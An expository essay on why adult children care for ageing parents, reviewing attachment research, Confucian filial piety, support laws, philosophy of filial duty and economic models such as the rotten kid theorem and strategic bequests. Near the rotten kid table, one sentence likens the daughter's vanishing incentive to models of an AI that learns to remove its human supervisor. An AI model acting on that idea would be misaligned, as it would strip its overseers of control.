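Morais and colleagues used this questionnaire in their Portuguese survey. They entered groups of variables one after another and recorded how much each added to the explained variation. For comprehending, the total was 24.6 per cent:

| Variables, in order of entry | Added to comprehending (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Age, gender, education, family and work | 6.4 |
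| Secure or insecure attachment | 0.1 |
| Views of oneself and others in caregiving | 16.0 |
| Attachment combined with recognising others' needs | 2.1 |

Attachment on its own therefore added almost nothing. The last row reflects a difference between secure and insecure people. Each extra point on the seven-point scale for recognising others' needs went with a score about 0.19 points higher on the six-point comprehending scale among secure people, and about 0.20 points lower among insecure people.

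Morais and colleagues draw on earlier research for a likely reason why someone who is good at noticing need would understand a parent less well. Secure people who see someone suffering tend to feel compassion and attend to the sufferer, while insecure people tend to feel distress of their own, which they can relieve either by helping or by staying away. An insecure daughter who readily notices her mother's troubles may therefore be upset by them more often. The effect is small, though, and the study did not measure distress.

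The variables explained less of the variation in distancing, 11.1 per cent, or 6.8 per cent after correcting for the number of variables in the model. Insecure people scored higher on distancing. Greater confidence in one's caregiving ability went with more distancing among secure people and less among insecure people. The pattern among secure people fits the idea that they can tolerate seeing a parent's faults.

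Morais and colleagues recruited participants through health and social services that were supporting the parents, and took those who were available and agreed, so the sample is not representative of Portuguese families. They questioned everyone only once, so a good relationship with an ageing parent may equally make people feel secure, rather than the reverse. Their attachment questionnaire covered relationships in general, so they would have counted a man as secure if he trusted his wife and friends completely but was wary of his father. That could partly explain why attachment added so little.

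### How well attachment predicts care

Attachment predicts more when researchers measure it towards the parent in question. In *Filial Maturity and Attachment Dimensions as Predictors for Prospective Caregiving Expectations* (2022), Smojver-Ažić and Banov Trošelj asked 296 Croatian adults aged 26 to 60 about one of their parents and how much care they expected to give that parent. Personal and family circumstances explained about 8 per cent of the differences in expected care. Attachment to the parent added 15.6 percentage points and filial maturity another 8.3. The attachment effect came from avoidance, with more avoidant children expecting to give less care. Anxiety made no difference once the other variables were in the model.

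Roughly a third of avoidance's effect on the help children expected to give ran through filial maturity, mostly because avoidant children understood their parents less, but most of the effect was direct. So a child who is uncomfortable with closeness to his mother will probably expect to do less for her even if he understands her well. These were only expectations, however, and people may help less than they expect to.

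Studies of people already giving care show a similar pattern. Karantzas, Evans and Foddy (2010), in *The role of attachment in current and future parent caregiving*, questioned 119 adult children and 148 older parents from other families. In both groups, attachment was related to present and future care after they controlled for demographic differences. Cassie (2021), in *Factors Associated with Attachment and Care Decisions*, surveyed 128 people caring for older parents. Those with less avoidant attachment were more likely to be caring for the parent in the community instead of having chosen a care facility. Anxiety, the other kind of insecurity, was unrelated to that choice.

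Very few researchers have followed the same families over time. Romano, Karantzas and colleagues (2022, *Carer burden*) followed 57 pairs of parents and children in Victoria, Australia, for six months. The children rated their attachment to the parent at the start and the burden of caring at the end, on a scale from 0 to 88 on which the average was 19. Each extra point of attachment anxiety, on a seven-point scale, went with 5.7 more points of burden, and each extra point of avoidance with 6.4 more. Both links remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for burden at the start.

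The researchers also filmed each pair discussing the hardest part of needing help. Insecure children felt less capable, and later more burdened, when the parent hinted at a need in a friendly way without saying what it was, for example by remarking that the stairs seem to get steeper. This result is tentative because only two of the eight models showed such an effect, and both only just reached statistical significance.

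Karachaliou, O'Dea and Monin (2025), in *The Role of Attachment Security in Adult Children's Caregiving for Parents*, studied 150 parents in the early stages of cognitive impairment, each with one adult child. Avoidant children saw fewer rewards in caring at the start, but attachment at that point did not predict how positively the children saw their role a year later. This does not contradict the Australian result, which concerned burden rather than reward. Neither study set out to predict how much care the children gave, and neither supports a confident claim that attachment determines how care will go.

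A systematic review by Karantzas, Simpson and others found 149 studies of care for older people that were presented as research on attachment, but only 26 per cent measured people's attachment styles. Many of the rest measured affection or closeness instead.

Parents' care for their children may depend less on the carer's own security than children's care for their parents does. *The Role of Attachment in Emotional Support Provision in Adult Child–Parent Relationships* (Carasso, Segel-Karpas and Estlein, 2026) reports a survey of 104 parent-child pairs in Israel, with parents aged 68 on average and children 36. Parents gave more emotional support to a child who was more insecure than they were, even when they were very insecure themselves. Children gave extra support to an insecure parent only if their own insecurity was fairly low. This would fit the idea that parental care is the sturdier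 instinct. However, most of these parents were not yet frail, and the pairs had volunteered together, so the sample probably lacks badly strained relationships.

A parent's need affects what children do more than what they intend to do. In the Croatian study, the parent's health did not improve the prediction of expected care, and in the Portuguese one, the parent's disability did not improve the prediction of filial maturity. *Filial Role Enactment by Adult Children* (Hamon, 1992) used a random sample of 144 pairs and explained 63.2 per cent of the variation in what children did for their parents. The parent's marital status had an effect of its own. The effect of the parent's health depended on whether the child was a son or a daughter, and the effect of affection depended on how far away the child lived.

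Memories of what the parent used to be like also matter. In *Recalled attributes of parents with Alzheimer's disease*, children's ratings of the parent before the illness explained an additional 2 to 11 percentage points of the variation in their caregiving and well-being.

Attachment is harder to separate from duty, because the two tend to go together. The more avoidant carers in Cassie's survey also reported a weaker sense of responsibility towards their parents. Cicirelli tried to separate the two in his 1993 study of daughters. Daughters who were more attached to their mothers did more for them, and so did daughters who felt more obliged to help, but those who felt more obliged also felt more burdened by it.

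## Filial piety and the duty to care for parents

The sense of obligation that weighed on the daughters in Cicirelli's study can also keep children caring for a parent when attachment gives them no reason to. For example, a man of fifty might have a father who drank and was hardly ever at home, and who now has Parkinson's disease and lives alone. The son takes no comfort from him, does not much like him and will inherit nothing. He still brings the shopping every Saturday because he thinks a son should. If he stopped, he would feel ashamed, his aunt would telephone to ask why, and the neighbours would talk.

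A norm of this kind applies to people because they are sons or daughters, so it applies to this man whatever he feels about his father. Its force comes partly from his own conscience and partly from people who would think less of him if he broke it, so his father need not do anything to maintain it. *Filial Obligation in Contemporary China* (Qi, 2015) quotes the psychologist Kwang-kuo Hwang, who traced the strength of obligations in Chinese society to their being public and building up over a long time.

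Some sociologists call the filial norms a person has absorbed "moral capital". *Evolution of the Conceptualization of Filial Piety in the Global Context* (Bedford and Yeh, 2021) reports that these sociologists introduced the term for cases in which gratitude and affection are too weak to explain the support children give, and argued that moral capital guarantees support even then. "Guarantees" is too strong, since most studies that compare filial norms with actual help find only a weak link. The link also depends on whose norms researchers measure. Parents' expectations have not clearly predicted how much help they get, even in studies that ran for years. Children's own sense of obligation has predicted it in five European countries and, for financial support, in China, Japan, Korea and Taiwan.

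### What the Confucian texts ask of a grown child

Filial piety, the norm of respect and care for one's parents, is central to Confucian ethics, and several of the classic passages concern a son who already has practical power over his parents because he provides their food. In passage 2.7 of the *Analects*, a collection of sayings compiled by his followers, Confucius (551–479 BCE) complains that people now call a man filial just for feeding his parents. People feed their dogs and horses too, he says, so without respect there is no difference. Some commentators take the line to mean that dogs and horses also serve people, but the point about respect is the same. *The impact of college students' dual filial piety on filial practice* (Du and Ge, 2026) quotes a saying from the *Book of Rites* that ranks honouring one's parents highest, not disgracing them next and merely supporting them lowest.

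Mencius, a Confucian philosopher of the fourth century BCE, gives an example of care without respect in passage 4A19 of the book named after him. Zengzi, a disciple of Confucius, always served his father wine and meat. When he cleared the table, he asked who should have the leftovers, and if his father asked whether there were any, he said yes. After his father died and Zengzi himself grew old, his son Zeng Yuan looked after him. Zeng Yuan also served wine and meat at every meal, but he did not ask who should have the leftovers. If his father asked whether there were any, he said no, because he meant to serve them again. Mencius says that Zeng Yuan nourished only his father's mouth and body, while Zengzi had nourished his father's wishes.

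Zengzi and his father ate equally well in old age. But Zengzi's father could still give food away, which was probably one of the few things he could still do for anyone. Zeng Yuan took that from his own father, Zengzi, with a small lie. He said no food was left so that he could serve the leftovers at Zengzi's next meal.

A son can serve his parents without agreeing with all their wishes. In *Analects* 4.18, Confucius advises a son to object gently and, if his parents will not listen, to stay respectful, not oppose them, and work hard for them without resentment. The *Classic of Filial Piety*, a later text, is firmer. In its chapter on remonstrance, Zengzi asks whether a son who obeys his father's orders counts as filial. Confucius, indignant at the question, replies that a son must argue when his father is about to do wrong, because a father whose son will argue with him does not sink into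 wrongdoing.

According to the *Book of Rites*, a minister who has protested three times without success should leave his ruler, but a son who has done the same should weep and follow his father. The anthropologist Francis Hsu thought that Confucian obedience was unconditional. David Jordan, another anthropologist, disagreed because remonstrance was itself part of filial piety, but he accepted that a son who failed to persuade his father still had to obey. On either reading, a son who has become stronger, richer and better informed than his father may use these advantages to persuade him, but may not overrule or leave him.

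The duty also continues after a parent can no longer do anything in return. In *Analects* 17.21, a disciple named Zai Wo suggests mourning a parent for one year instead of the customary three. Confucius asks whether he would feel at ease eating good rice and wearing fine clothes after a year. Zai Wo says he would, and Confucius tells him to go ahead, leaving only his conscience and his teacher's opinion to hold him to the custom. After Zai Wo leaves, Confucius calls him unfeeling and remarks that a child does not leave its parents' arms until it is three years old. The three years of mourning thus correspond to the years when the child could do nothing for itself, although Confucius does not present the mourning as a full return for that care.

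*The History and the Future of the Psychology of Filial Piety* (Bedford and Yeh, 2019) describes an early period in which filial piety rested mainly on affection and on returning what one had received. The emphasis changed after Confucius, and from the Han dynasty (206 BCE to 220 CE) until the end of the empire in 1911, filial piety rested mainly on deference to superiors. The senior person made the decisions, and children suppressed their own wishes. Emperors had a reason to favour this version, because a father's authority served as a model of their own. Under it, a man of forty could earn the family's living while his father of seventy, who could no longer work, kept the right to decide where the son lived and whom he married.

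### Two kinds of filial piety

Psychologists in Chinese societies began to measure filial piety in the 1970s and 1980s, and for some time they disagreed about whether it was good for people and whether it was dying out. David Ho, who developed one of the earliest measures, found that people with strong filial attitudes tended to favor controlling, harsh parenting. Other researchers linked filial piety to warmth and close families. Bedford and Yeh trace much of the dispute to the questionnaires. Of the 22 statements in the scale Ho and a colleague used, 21 concerned submission, sacrifice and obedience, one mentioned respect, and none mentioned affection.

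In 2003, Kuang-Hui Yeh and Olwen Bedford proposed the dual filial piety model, which divides filial piety into two components. Reciprocal filial piety is gratitude and affection that grow out of years of daily life together. It leads children to look after their parents emotionally as well as physically and financially, and parent and child relate as equal individuals. Authoritarian filial piety is obedience to the role of son or daughter, in which the parent ranks above the child. It includes putting the parents' wishes before one's own, continuing the family line and protecting its reputation.

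Their questionnaire has eight statements for each component. In the version Du and Ge used, people rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). One authoritarian statement is "When you disagree with your parents, you should follow their opinions", and one reciprocal statement is "Pay more attention to your parents' physical health". Each component is scored separately, so someone can be high on both, neither or only one. Bedford and Yeh call people who are high on both "balanced" and think these people find it easiest to combine their parents' needs with their own. People who are high only on the authoritarian component tend to experience filial piety as self-sacrifice.

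The two halves may not be separate. Du and Ge questioned 821 college students in Guizhou, in south-western China, in 2025 and found a correlation of −0.65 between the two scores. In that sample, students who valued gratitude mostly rejected obedience, so the scale came close to measuring a single preference from opposite ends.

### How each kind relates to care

In work that Bedford and Yeh review, people who scored higher on reciprocal filial piety gave their parents more financial and emotional support and more help with household chores, while higher authoritarian scores were associated only with more help with chores. Among adult children looking after parents at the end of life, reciprocal but not authoritarian filial piety was associated with less strain on the children and a greater sense of worth in the parents. *Filial piety and older adult caregiving among Chinese and Chinese-American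 families* lists authoritarian filial piety as a risk to the mental health of Chinese-American carers.

These are mostly correlations at one point in time. Children with kind parents will readily agree that children should be grateful, and they would probably have helped anyway. *More Filial Piety from Adult Children, More Positive Self-Perception of Aging* (2023) used a stronger design, based on a Chinese survey of 2,387 pairs of parents and children whose average ages were 80 and 49. The survey measured the children's filial piety in 2002 and the parents' view of their own ageing in 2002 and 2005. Only reciprocal filial piety in the child predicted an improvement in the parent's view, but a good relationship before 2002 could explain both the piety and the improvement.

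Among Du and Ge's students, both kinds of filial piety were only very weakly correlated with what the students reported doing for their parents. The correlation was 0.08 for the reciprocal kind and −0.09 for the authoritarian kind, so each accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation. Neither kind had a significant direct association once Du and Ge took account of how well the students got on with their parents and how clearly they recognised children's responsibilities. But most students have no frail parent to look after, and the questionnaire on filial practice included items on matters such as planning one's monthly living expenses.

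Lin, Weng and Wang (2024), in *The Evolution of Filial Piety to Intergenerational Support in Taiwan*, analyzed a 2016 survey of adults. Among those born between 1965 and 1980, people with more reciprocal filial piety gave their parents more emotional support and more help in the house. Among those born between 1946 and 1964, people with more authoritarian filial piety gave more money and more help in the house, although both results fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

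A son who brings his father's shopping on Saturdays fits the pattern of authoritarian filial piety. Bedford and Yeh think it works by making children meet the minimum that society expects of them. Other people can check whether the son shops, cleans and gives money, but they can't easily check whether he is pleased to see his father. If the father could rely only on this norm, he would have food in the house but might not have much conversation.

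A duty that doesn't depend on affection can also bind children to parents who exploit that duty. Until the 1990s, some poor families in Taiwan indentured their young daughters to brothels, usually to pay medical or gambling debts, and appealed to filial piety to get their consent. Bedford and Yeh report that the girls said nobody had forced them, although they had little choice. People in their home communities admired them for the sacrifice.

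### Which kind has weakened

The table shows average scores from national surveys in three places. The questions and scales differ, so the figures are comparable only within each country.

| Survey | Group | Authoritarian | Reciprocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2006 | 4.82 | 5.86 |
| China | 2017 | 4.67 | 6.09 |
| Japan | 2006 | 4.38 | – |
| Japan | 2017 | 4.12 | – |
| Japan | 2018 | 4.09 | – |
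| Taiwan, 2016 | Born before 1945 | 2.9 | No difference between generations |
| Taiwan, 2016 | Born 1946–1964 | 2.55 | |
| Taiwan, 2016 | Born 1965–1980 | 2.4 | |

Authoritarian filial piety was weaker in the later surveys or the younger generations in Japan, China and Taiwan. Reciprocal filial piety grew in China and was equally strong in all three generations in Taiwan. The Japanese survey didn't measure the reciprocal kind, because its only two statements on filial piety were both authoritarian. The Chinese changes are small, on a scale from 1 to 7. The Taiwanese figures, from Lin and colleagues, come from a single year, so the older people may always have believed more in obedience or come to do so once they had grown children.

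This divergence does not show up in a single score for filial piety. *The transition of eldercare responsibility and traditional filial piety concepts* (2024) uses the same Chinese surveys but adds up the answers to seven statements, which range from a father's authority and the need for a male heir to gratitude for one's upbringing. The average total barely changed, from 37.46 out of 49 in 2006 to 37.86 in 2017, because the rise in gratitude and the fall in obedience nearly cancelled out.

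Education and income are plausible reasons for the decline in obedience. A daughter with a degree and a salary has less need of her father's permission. According to Bedford and Yeh, authoritarian filial piety in Chinese societies is associated with less education and lower socioeconomic status, and reciprocal filial piety with more education and higher status. But these comparisons between people don't show that education or income changed anyone's views, and other things changed in the same decades, including family size.

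One of those changes has better causal evidence. Yu, Hu and Xue (2025), in *For Whom Do Views Change*, compared Chinese parents whose first child was a girl with those whose first child was a boy. The sex of a first child is nearly random, so differences between the two groups probably come from having a daughter. Parents whose first child was a girl believed less in authoritarian filial piety and more in the reciprocal kind. Yu and colleagues explain that a married daughter traditionally joins her husband's household, which weakens her parents' attachment to the old hierarchy, and that daughters are more likely than sons to help when a parent is ill. As families had fewer children, more of them had only a daughter.

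Young people in China have not rejected the duty to care for their parents, even though obedience has declined. *The transition of eldercare responsibility* found that more than half of respondents thought children should be chiefly responsible for old people, and that younger generations were more likely to think so than people born around the 1940s. Support for this answer also fell with age, while older people were more inclined to name the government or old people themselves. The people who would have to give the care therefore endorsed the duty more often than those who would receive it. Both groups may be sincere, but it is easier for a man of twenty-five to accept a duty that he will not have to perform for another thirty years.

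These trends weaken the case for relying on a norm to replace affection. Reciprocal filial piety, as Yeh and Bedford define it, largely consists of affection and gratitude, so it is likely to be weakest where the relationship is poor. Authoritarian filial piety would still bind a child who feels neither, but that kind has declined.

### Laws that require children to support parents

Governments can use the law to make children support their parents when custom no longer does. In China, children have had a legal duty to support their parents since the Marriage Law of 1950, and the 1980 law gave parents who cannot provide for themselves the right to demand payments. In the mid-1980s the authorities added the Family Support Agreement, a contract in which parents and children set out what the children will provide. Signing is voluntary, but a child who breaks the agreement can face prosecution.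 Some local governments also required adult children to pay their parents a monthly allowance and take them for a monthly haircut. Since 2013, family members who live apart from an old person have also had a legal duty to visit or keep in touch often. That year a court in Wuxi ordered a woman to visit her 77-year-old mother at least once every two months.

Bedford and Yeh cite a study which found that the Family Support Agreement made family relations less spontaneous, flexible and affectionate and led to more lawsuits. They think the government was using authoritarian means to produce reciprocal filial piety, which was unlikely to work. Another possible reason is that the families who most needed a written contract were already on bad terms.

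Under Singapore's 1995 Maintenance of Parents Act, residents aged 60 or over who cannot support themselves can ask a special tribunal to order their children to pay a monthly allowance or a lump sum. They must try conciliation first. The tribunal considers what each child can afford, and it can reduce or refuse the claim if the parent abandoned, abused or neglected the child.

In the United States, laws requiring adults to support their poor parents descend from the English Poor Relief Act of 1601, which was meant to keep poor people from becoming a charge on the public. Twenty-six states still had such a law in 2019, but several others had repealed theirs after Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes, began to pay for much of the care of poor old people. Courts rarely apply the remaining laws. The best-known exception is the case of John Pittas in Pennsylvania.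 His mother spent months in a nursing home after a car accident and then moved to Greece, leaving a bill of about $93,000. The home sued him, and in 2012 an appeal court held that he had to pay. His mother had made no claim against him, and the law protected the nursing home's income.

Parents seldom sue their children for support. Canadian provinces passed parental support laws during the Depression of the 1930s, but a historical study found only 58 reported cases between 1933 and 1963. The laws may still have an effect, because a son who knows he could lose in court may pay beforehand. But a mother who sues her son may win an allowance and lose his visits, and many parents would rather go without the money. A legal duty also depends on a court that can enforce it, which is possible against a rich son because the state is more powerful than he is.

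Several of these laws make an exception for bad parents. Besides Singapore's, Pennsylvania's law exempts children from supporting a parent who abandoned them for ten years during childhood, and a bill in the Philippines would let courts refuse or reduce support for parents who abused or neglected their children. Lawmakers in these places seem to think the duty depends at least partly on what the parent did. The Chinese survey, by contrast, asked people whether children should treat their parents well no matter how the parents behave.

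### What a much stronger child might owe

Philosophers have given different accounts of where filial duty comes from, and some work better than others when parent and child differ greatly in power. Suppose, for example, that a healthy, very well-paid surgeon of 55 has an 84-year-old father who worked as a bus driver and brought her up kindly. He has no savings, and since a second stroke he can say only a few words. He can no longer advise her, mind her children or help her in any other way. Does she still owe him anything?

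If she has a debt to him for the cost and trouble of her upbringing, his present weakness makes no difference, since a debtor still owes the debt after becoming richer than the creditor. But she might use her salary to repay every pound he ever spent on her, with interest, and on this view she would then owe him no more than she owes a stranger. A stronger child could therefore end the duty sooner. The philosopher Simon Keller, in *Four Theories of Filial Duty* (2006), also objects that on this view the size of the debt should depend on what the parents spent, so a sickly child who needed years of expensive treatment would owe more than a healthy brother, which few people believe.

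In Confucian thought, as Bedford and Yeh describe it, children owe their parents a debt they can never repay, because their parents gave them life. Aristotle also thought the debt could not be repaid, and concluded that a father may disown his son but a son may not disown his father, since a debtor cannot release himself. On this view the duty is permanent, but there is no way to tell how much is enough.

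The American philosopher Jane English rejected the idea of a debt in *What Do Grown Children Owe Their Parents?* (1979), answering the title's question with "nothing". She distinguished favours from the things that friends do for each other. If someone asks a neighbour to collect the post while he is away and she does so, he owes her a similar favour. Sacrifices that people make out of love, without being asked, create no such debt. In her view, parents who pay for music lessons and later ask for the money back are misdescribing what they did as a loan.

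### Does anyone owe a debt for being created?

Another objection to the claim that children owe their parents for life itself is that the child did not ask to exist, and before conception there was nobody for the parents to do a favour. The parents also had their own reasons for wanting a child, or had none. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Immanuel Kant argued that because parents bring a person into the world on their own initiative and without that person's consent, the obligation falls on them to make the child content with its condition as far as they can.

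If Kant is right, the bus driver was obliged to feed his daughter, and people do not usually owe repayment to someone who has merely met an obligation. A defender of the debt could fairly reply that he did much more than the minimum, because he worked extra shifts so that she could stay at school, and nobody could have blamed him if he had not. But this bases the debt on her upbringing, so she would still owe nothing for having been created.

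The objection applies with more force to a company that builds an AI system. The company decides both that the system will exist and what it will be like, usually for the company's own purposes, and may sell the system's work from the first day. People who propose that AI should treat its makers with filial piety therefore need a reason other than that they made it.

### Gratitude, friendship and special goods

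Gratitude answers both objections better than debt does. A swimmer can be grateful to the lifeguard who rescued him, although rescuing people is the lifeguard's job. In Bedford and Yeh's summary, the philosopher Jeffrey Blustein thinks that filial duties rest on gratitude. A child cannot settle this gratitude and can express it only through a continuing relationship that affirms the parent's importance. On this view, the surgeon still has a duty to her father after her success and his strokes, because the duty is based on what he did decades ago.

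It is harder to say what gratitude requires. Keller points out that people generally express gratitude in modest ways, even for large benefits. The rescued swimmer should thank the lifeguard and perhaps send a present, but need not nurse him in old age. Blustein can answer that a bottle of wine would be an absurd response to eighteen years of a parent's attention. Gratitude also depends on how the parent behaved, so it gives the man with the shopping little reason to visit a father who was never there.

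Jane English thought that grown children owe their parents what friends owe each other. The parents' sacrifices matter because they helped create a loving relationship, and that relationship now gives the children reasons to help. Friends do not keep accounts, so it does not count against a bus driver that he can do nothing for his parents in return. On English's view, the extent of the duty depends on what one friend needs and the other can give, so a surgeon should do more than the bus driver because she has more.

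However, English accepted that this duty lasts only as long as the friendship does. If the surgeon had stopped caring about her father, she would owe him nothing as a daughter, even though that is when he would most need the duty's protection. Keller objects that people may let a friendship fade because they have grown apart, but most would think badly of a woman who dropped her mother for that reason. Inequality alone may also end the friendship. Aristotle thought that friendship cannot survive too great a gap in virtue, wealth or anything else, and gave the distance between gods and human beings as his clearest case. A stroke creates a smaller gap than that, but the father and daughter can no longer do most of the things that friends do together.

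Keller bases his own proposal on "special goods", which parents can get from their children and from almost nobody else. For example, a father can enjoy hearing about his daughter's life as the life of the child he raised, or feel that something of his own will continue in her. Medical treatment and a ride to the hospital are not special goods, because other people can provide them. Children receive special goods from their parents too. Keller argues that a daughter has a duty to provide such goods to her father because he has given them to her within their relationship and she can give them to him.

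This duty does not weaken when the daughter becomes much more powerful, because money cannot buy a substitute for her. She could hire the best nurses and would still fail her father if she never visited. The theory also explains why a duty might remain between a parent and child who are not friends, since a mother may long to hear from a son whose opinions she cannot stand.

Keller's theory is less clear about parents who can give nothing back. If the duty requires special goods to flow in both directions now, it ends when the father can no longer supply any. If it is enough that he supplied them in the past, the duty continues, but it then relies on something close to gratitude. A father with dementia who no longer recognises his daughter may also get as much comfort from a kind nurse who holds his hand. The theory would then give the daughter fewer reasons to visit just as he became most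 helpless, although she might reasonably still think that he would have wanted her there.

In *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), the political philosopher Robert Goodin gave the duty to help the weak a more direct basis. He argued that people have special duties towards those who are especially vulnerable to what they do. On this account, the daughter's duty grows as the gap in power between her and her father widens, whether or not he can repay anything, was a good parent or is still a friend. But the duty has no necessary connection with being a parent. A neighbour would have the same duty if she were the only person who could look after him, and the daughter might have none left if she arranged for others to meet all his needs.

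## Care when parents can no longer reward or punish

A retired bus driver with no savings has only his company to offer his daughter, a surgeon. A father who owns a house and has not yet signed his will can reward attentive children and disinherit the others, without help from a court or social pressure from neighbours. If much of the care adult children give their parents is a response to this kind of leverage, that care should weaken when parents lose it, and ordinary families would be a poor guide to how the strong treat a former caregiver who has nothing left to offer.

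### How a parent's money can make a selfish child helpful

In 1974 the economist Gary Becker argued that a generous parent can lead even a selfish child to act in the family's interest. His "rotten kid theorem" concerns a household head who cares about every member and gives money to each. *The Rotten Kid Theorem* (Bergstrom, 2005) presents the proof as a two-stage game. First, the children choose actions that determine the family's total income. The head then divides that income by making gifts. If every child's share grows with the total, each child gets the most by making the total as large as possible.

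Suppose a father has an income of 100 and his selfish daughter has 20. He cares about her consumption as much as his own, and an extra pound matters less to him the more its recipient already has. Economists often write such preferences as the sum of two logarithms. If he gives her an amount g, he wants to make

ln(100 − g) + ln(20 + g)

as large as possible, and this happens when 100 − g equals 20 + g. He therefore gives her 40, and each of them consumes 60.

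Now the daughter gets a chance to give up 5 of her own income to raise his by 10, perhaps by taking a day off work to mend the roof of his shop. She would have 15 and he would have 110. He would then give her 47.5, so that each consumed 62.5. She gains 2.5 by helping him, although she cares only about herself. Harming him would leave her worse off. If she gained 5 by costing him 10, they would have 115 in total and she would end up with 57.5.

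The parent doesn't need to catch his daughter causing a loss. The economist David Friedman points out in *The Economics of Altruism* that the parent would adjust his gift in the same way if a third party or the weather had caused the loss. The daughter behaves well because her income depends on his, and he never has to threaten her.

All this depends on the father being rich enough to keep giving. If he has 100 and the daughter earns 200, he would like each of them to have 150, but he cannot take 50 from her, so he gives nothing. Mending the roof then leaves her with 195 instead of 200. The table shows what the same favour is worth to her at different incomes, with his fixed at 100.

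| Daughter's income | His gift if she does nothing | What she consumes if she does nothing | What she consumes if she helps | Her gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 60 | 62.5 | +2.5 |
| 90 | 5 | 95 | 97.5 | +2.5 |
| 104 | 0 | 104 | 104.5 | +0.5 |
| 110 | 0 | 110 | 107.5 | −2.5 |
| 200 | 0 | 200 | 195 | −5 |

As a daughter grows richer, her incentive to help her father stays the same until she catches up with him, then disappears within a narrow range of incomes. Her father would learn nothing about what she would do at an income of 200 from how she behaved at 90. Some models of an AI that learns to remove its human supervisor have a similar threshold.

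The order of events matters too. If he hands over the 40 at the start of the year, before she has decided about the roof, she already has her 60, and mending the roof leaves her 5 worse off. The economist Jack Hirshleifer made this objection in a 1977 article that set Becker against Shakespeare. King Lear divides his kingdom between two of his daughters while he is still alive, and then has nothing left to influence them with.

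Bergstrom notes that the theorem also fails under "slight concessions toward realism", such as assuming that children care about how they spend their time as well as about what they can buy. A son who enjoys his leisure may work too little, because his father's gifts will replace part of the income he loses. Looking after an old parent takes a great deal of time, much of it unpleasant, so the theorem is least reliable for this kind of activity.

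The biologist Richard Alexander, whose views Bergstrom compares with Becker's, at first argued that natural selection makes offspring serve the family's reproductive success. When Richard Dawkins objected that this conflicts with Hamilton's theory, Alexander conceded the point but added that a parent is bigger and stronger and can therefore impose its will. This is true of a toddler's mother, but by the time she is eighty her child is the stronger one and, by the same argument, can impose its will on her.

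Becker's argument works in reverse if the richer daughter cares about her father. If she has 200 and weighs his consumption equally with her own, she will give him 50, and he will then have a selfish reason to look after her interests. The theorem explains why the weaker party behaves well towards a generous stronger one, but it assumes that generosity, which is in doubt after a power reversal.

### What an inheritance can buy

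Elderly parents who can no longer earn a living may still have leverage over their children, because they can decide in a will who gets the house. Bernheim, Shleifer and Summers (1985), in *The Strategic Bequest Motive*, proposed that parents use this power deliberately, by keeping wealth in forms they can leave to others and making each child's share depend on how that child behaves.

A widow with two daughters and a £300,000 house might tell them that each will inherit half if both visit every week, and that a daughter who stops visiting will get nothing. Each daughter will keep visiting as long as £150,000 is worth more to her than avoiding the trouble. *The strategic bequest motive* (Angelini, 2007) gives two conditions for the threat to be believable. The widow needs at least two possible heirs, because few people would believe a threat to disinherit everyone. She must also convince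 them that the money will still be there when she dies. A house is more convincing than a bank account because it is hard to sell in secret.

Bernheim and his colleagues tested the idea on the Longitudinal Retirement History Survey, which followed Americans through their late fifties and sixties. They measured attention by how often children visited and telephoned. Parents with more wealth to bequeath had more contact with each child if they had two or more children, but not if they had only one. That contrast is the most persuasive part of the study, because if children simply preferred visiting rich parents, only children should do so too.

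Later researchers have not always found the same thing. When Maria Perozek (1998) used a different American survey with more information about the children and their families, the link between parents' wealth and children's attention largely disappeared. Mark Wilhelm (1996) found in tax records that about two-thirds of American parents with more than one child divided their estates exactly equally, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that parents use inheritances to reward attention. Equal shares could still fit that idea if the threat of a smaller inheritance made all the children attentive and so never had to be carried out, but siblings seldom give equal amounts of care.

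Angelini studied 14,690 grown children in ten countries of continental Europe, where the law usually reserves part of an estate for the children. Parents with more property had more frequent contact with their children, while savings and other financial wealth made no difference. Contact was also more frequent where the law let parents leave a larger share to somebody else. The strategic account predicts both results. But wealth and contact might have a common cause, such as a happy family, so Angelini estimated parents' wealth from their education and the number of rooms in their home. This helps only if education and number of rooms affect contact solely through wealth, and spare bedrooms also make it easier to bring the grandchildren to visit. The measure of contact also includes telephone calls and letters, which take far less effort than bathing a parent.

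Motives seem to differ between countries as well. In *Bequests*, Horioka (2025) reports surveys in which 65 per cent of respondents in Japan, 55 per cent in China, 33 per cent in the United States and 22 per cent in India had a selfish motive for leaving a bequest, meaning that they wanted something in return, such as care, money in old age or someone to continue the family line or business. People may be reluctant to describe their own motives as selfish, and this reluctance probably varies between countries too.

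A more direct test is whether children who give care get paid for it. Brown, in *Social Security Reform and the Exchange of Bequests for Elder Care*, found that American children rarely receive direct payment for their help and that unmarried parents' lifetime gifts do not favour the children who care for them. Bequests and life insurance, however, went disproportionately to caregivers. Groneck (2017), in *Bequests and informal long-term care*, found that caring for a parent increased both an American child's chance of inheriting and the amount inherited.

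Hunt (2025), in *Sharing the caring?*, repeated this analysis with more years of data and got a similar average. Among children whose parents left anything, caregivers received about $16,200 more than their siblings, but only 54 per cent of children had such parents. When Hunt included the rest and dropped the richest tenth of families, the difference shrank to about $3,200. A full-time home aide costs around $4,760 a month at the same prices, so the typical caregiver's extra inheritance would cover less than a month of care, though caregiving can last for years.

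Some of these children may have hoped for more, since the hope of inheriting a house would have influenced a son even if nursing bills later used it up. But hopes of an inheritance do not explain who in the family does the work. A sick American parent without a spouse gets about 32 hours of care a month from daughters and 12 from sons, although parents do not generally pay daughters three times as much. In a model that Hunt fitted to the data, giving sons and daughters the same preferences about caring shrank the gap by 81 per cent, whereas differences in wages mattered far less. "Preferences" here covers affection, habit and whatever the family expects of a daughter, and the model does not separate them. The result does suggest that money is a minor part of the explanation in the United States.

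Parents can also lose the leverage a will gives them. A parent with advanced dementia may no longer be legally able to change the will, and children who know this have nothing more to gain or fear from it when the parent needs the most help.

### Rules that do not depend on the old

Selfish people might support parents who can no longer reward or punish them, if they are thinking of their own old age. The economist Alessandro Cigno, in *A constitutional theory of the family*, describes a family governed by an unwritten "constitution". Every adult must spend at least a fixed amount on each of her young children. She must also give a fixed amount to her own mother, but only if her mother followed the same rules.

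In Cigno's model, the young and the old cannot punish anyone, and only an adult can punish another adult. If a woman abandons a mother who kept the rules, her mother cannot punish her. But the woman has now broken the rules herself, so when she is old, her own children are entitled to give her nothing, and it is in their interest to do so. The prospect of losing their support gives her a reason to support her mother.

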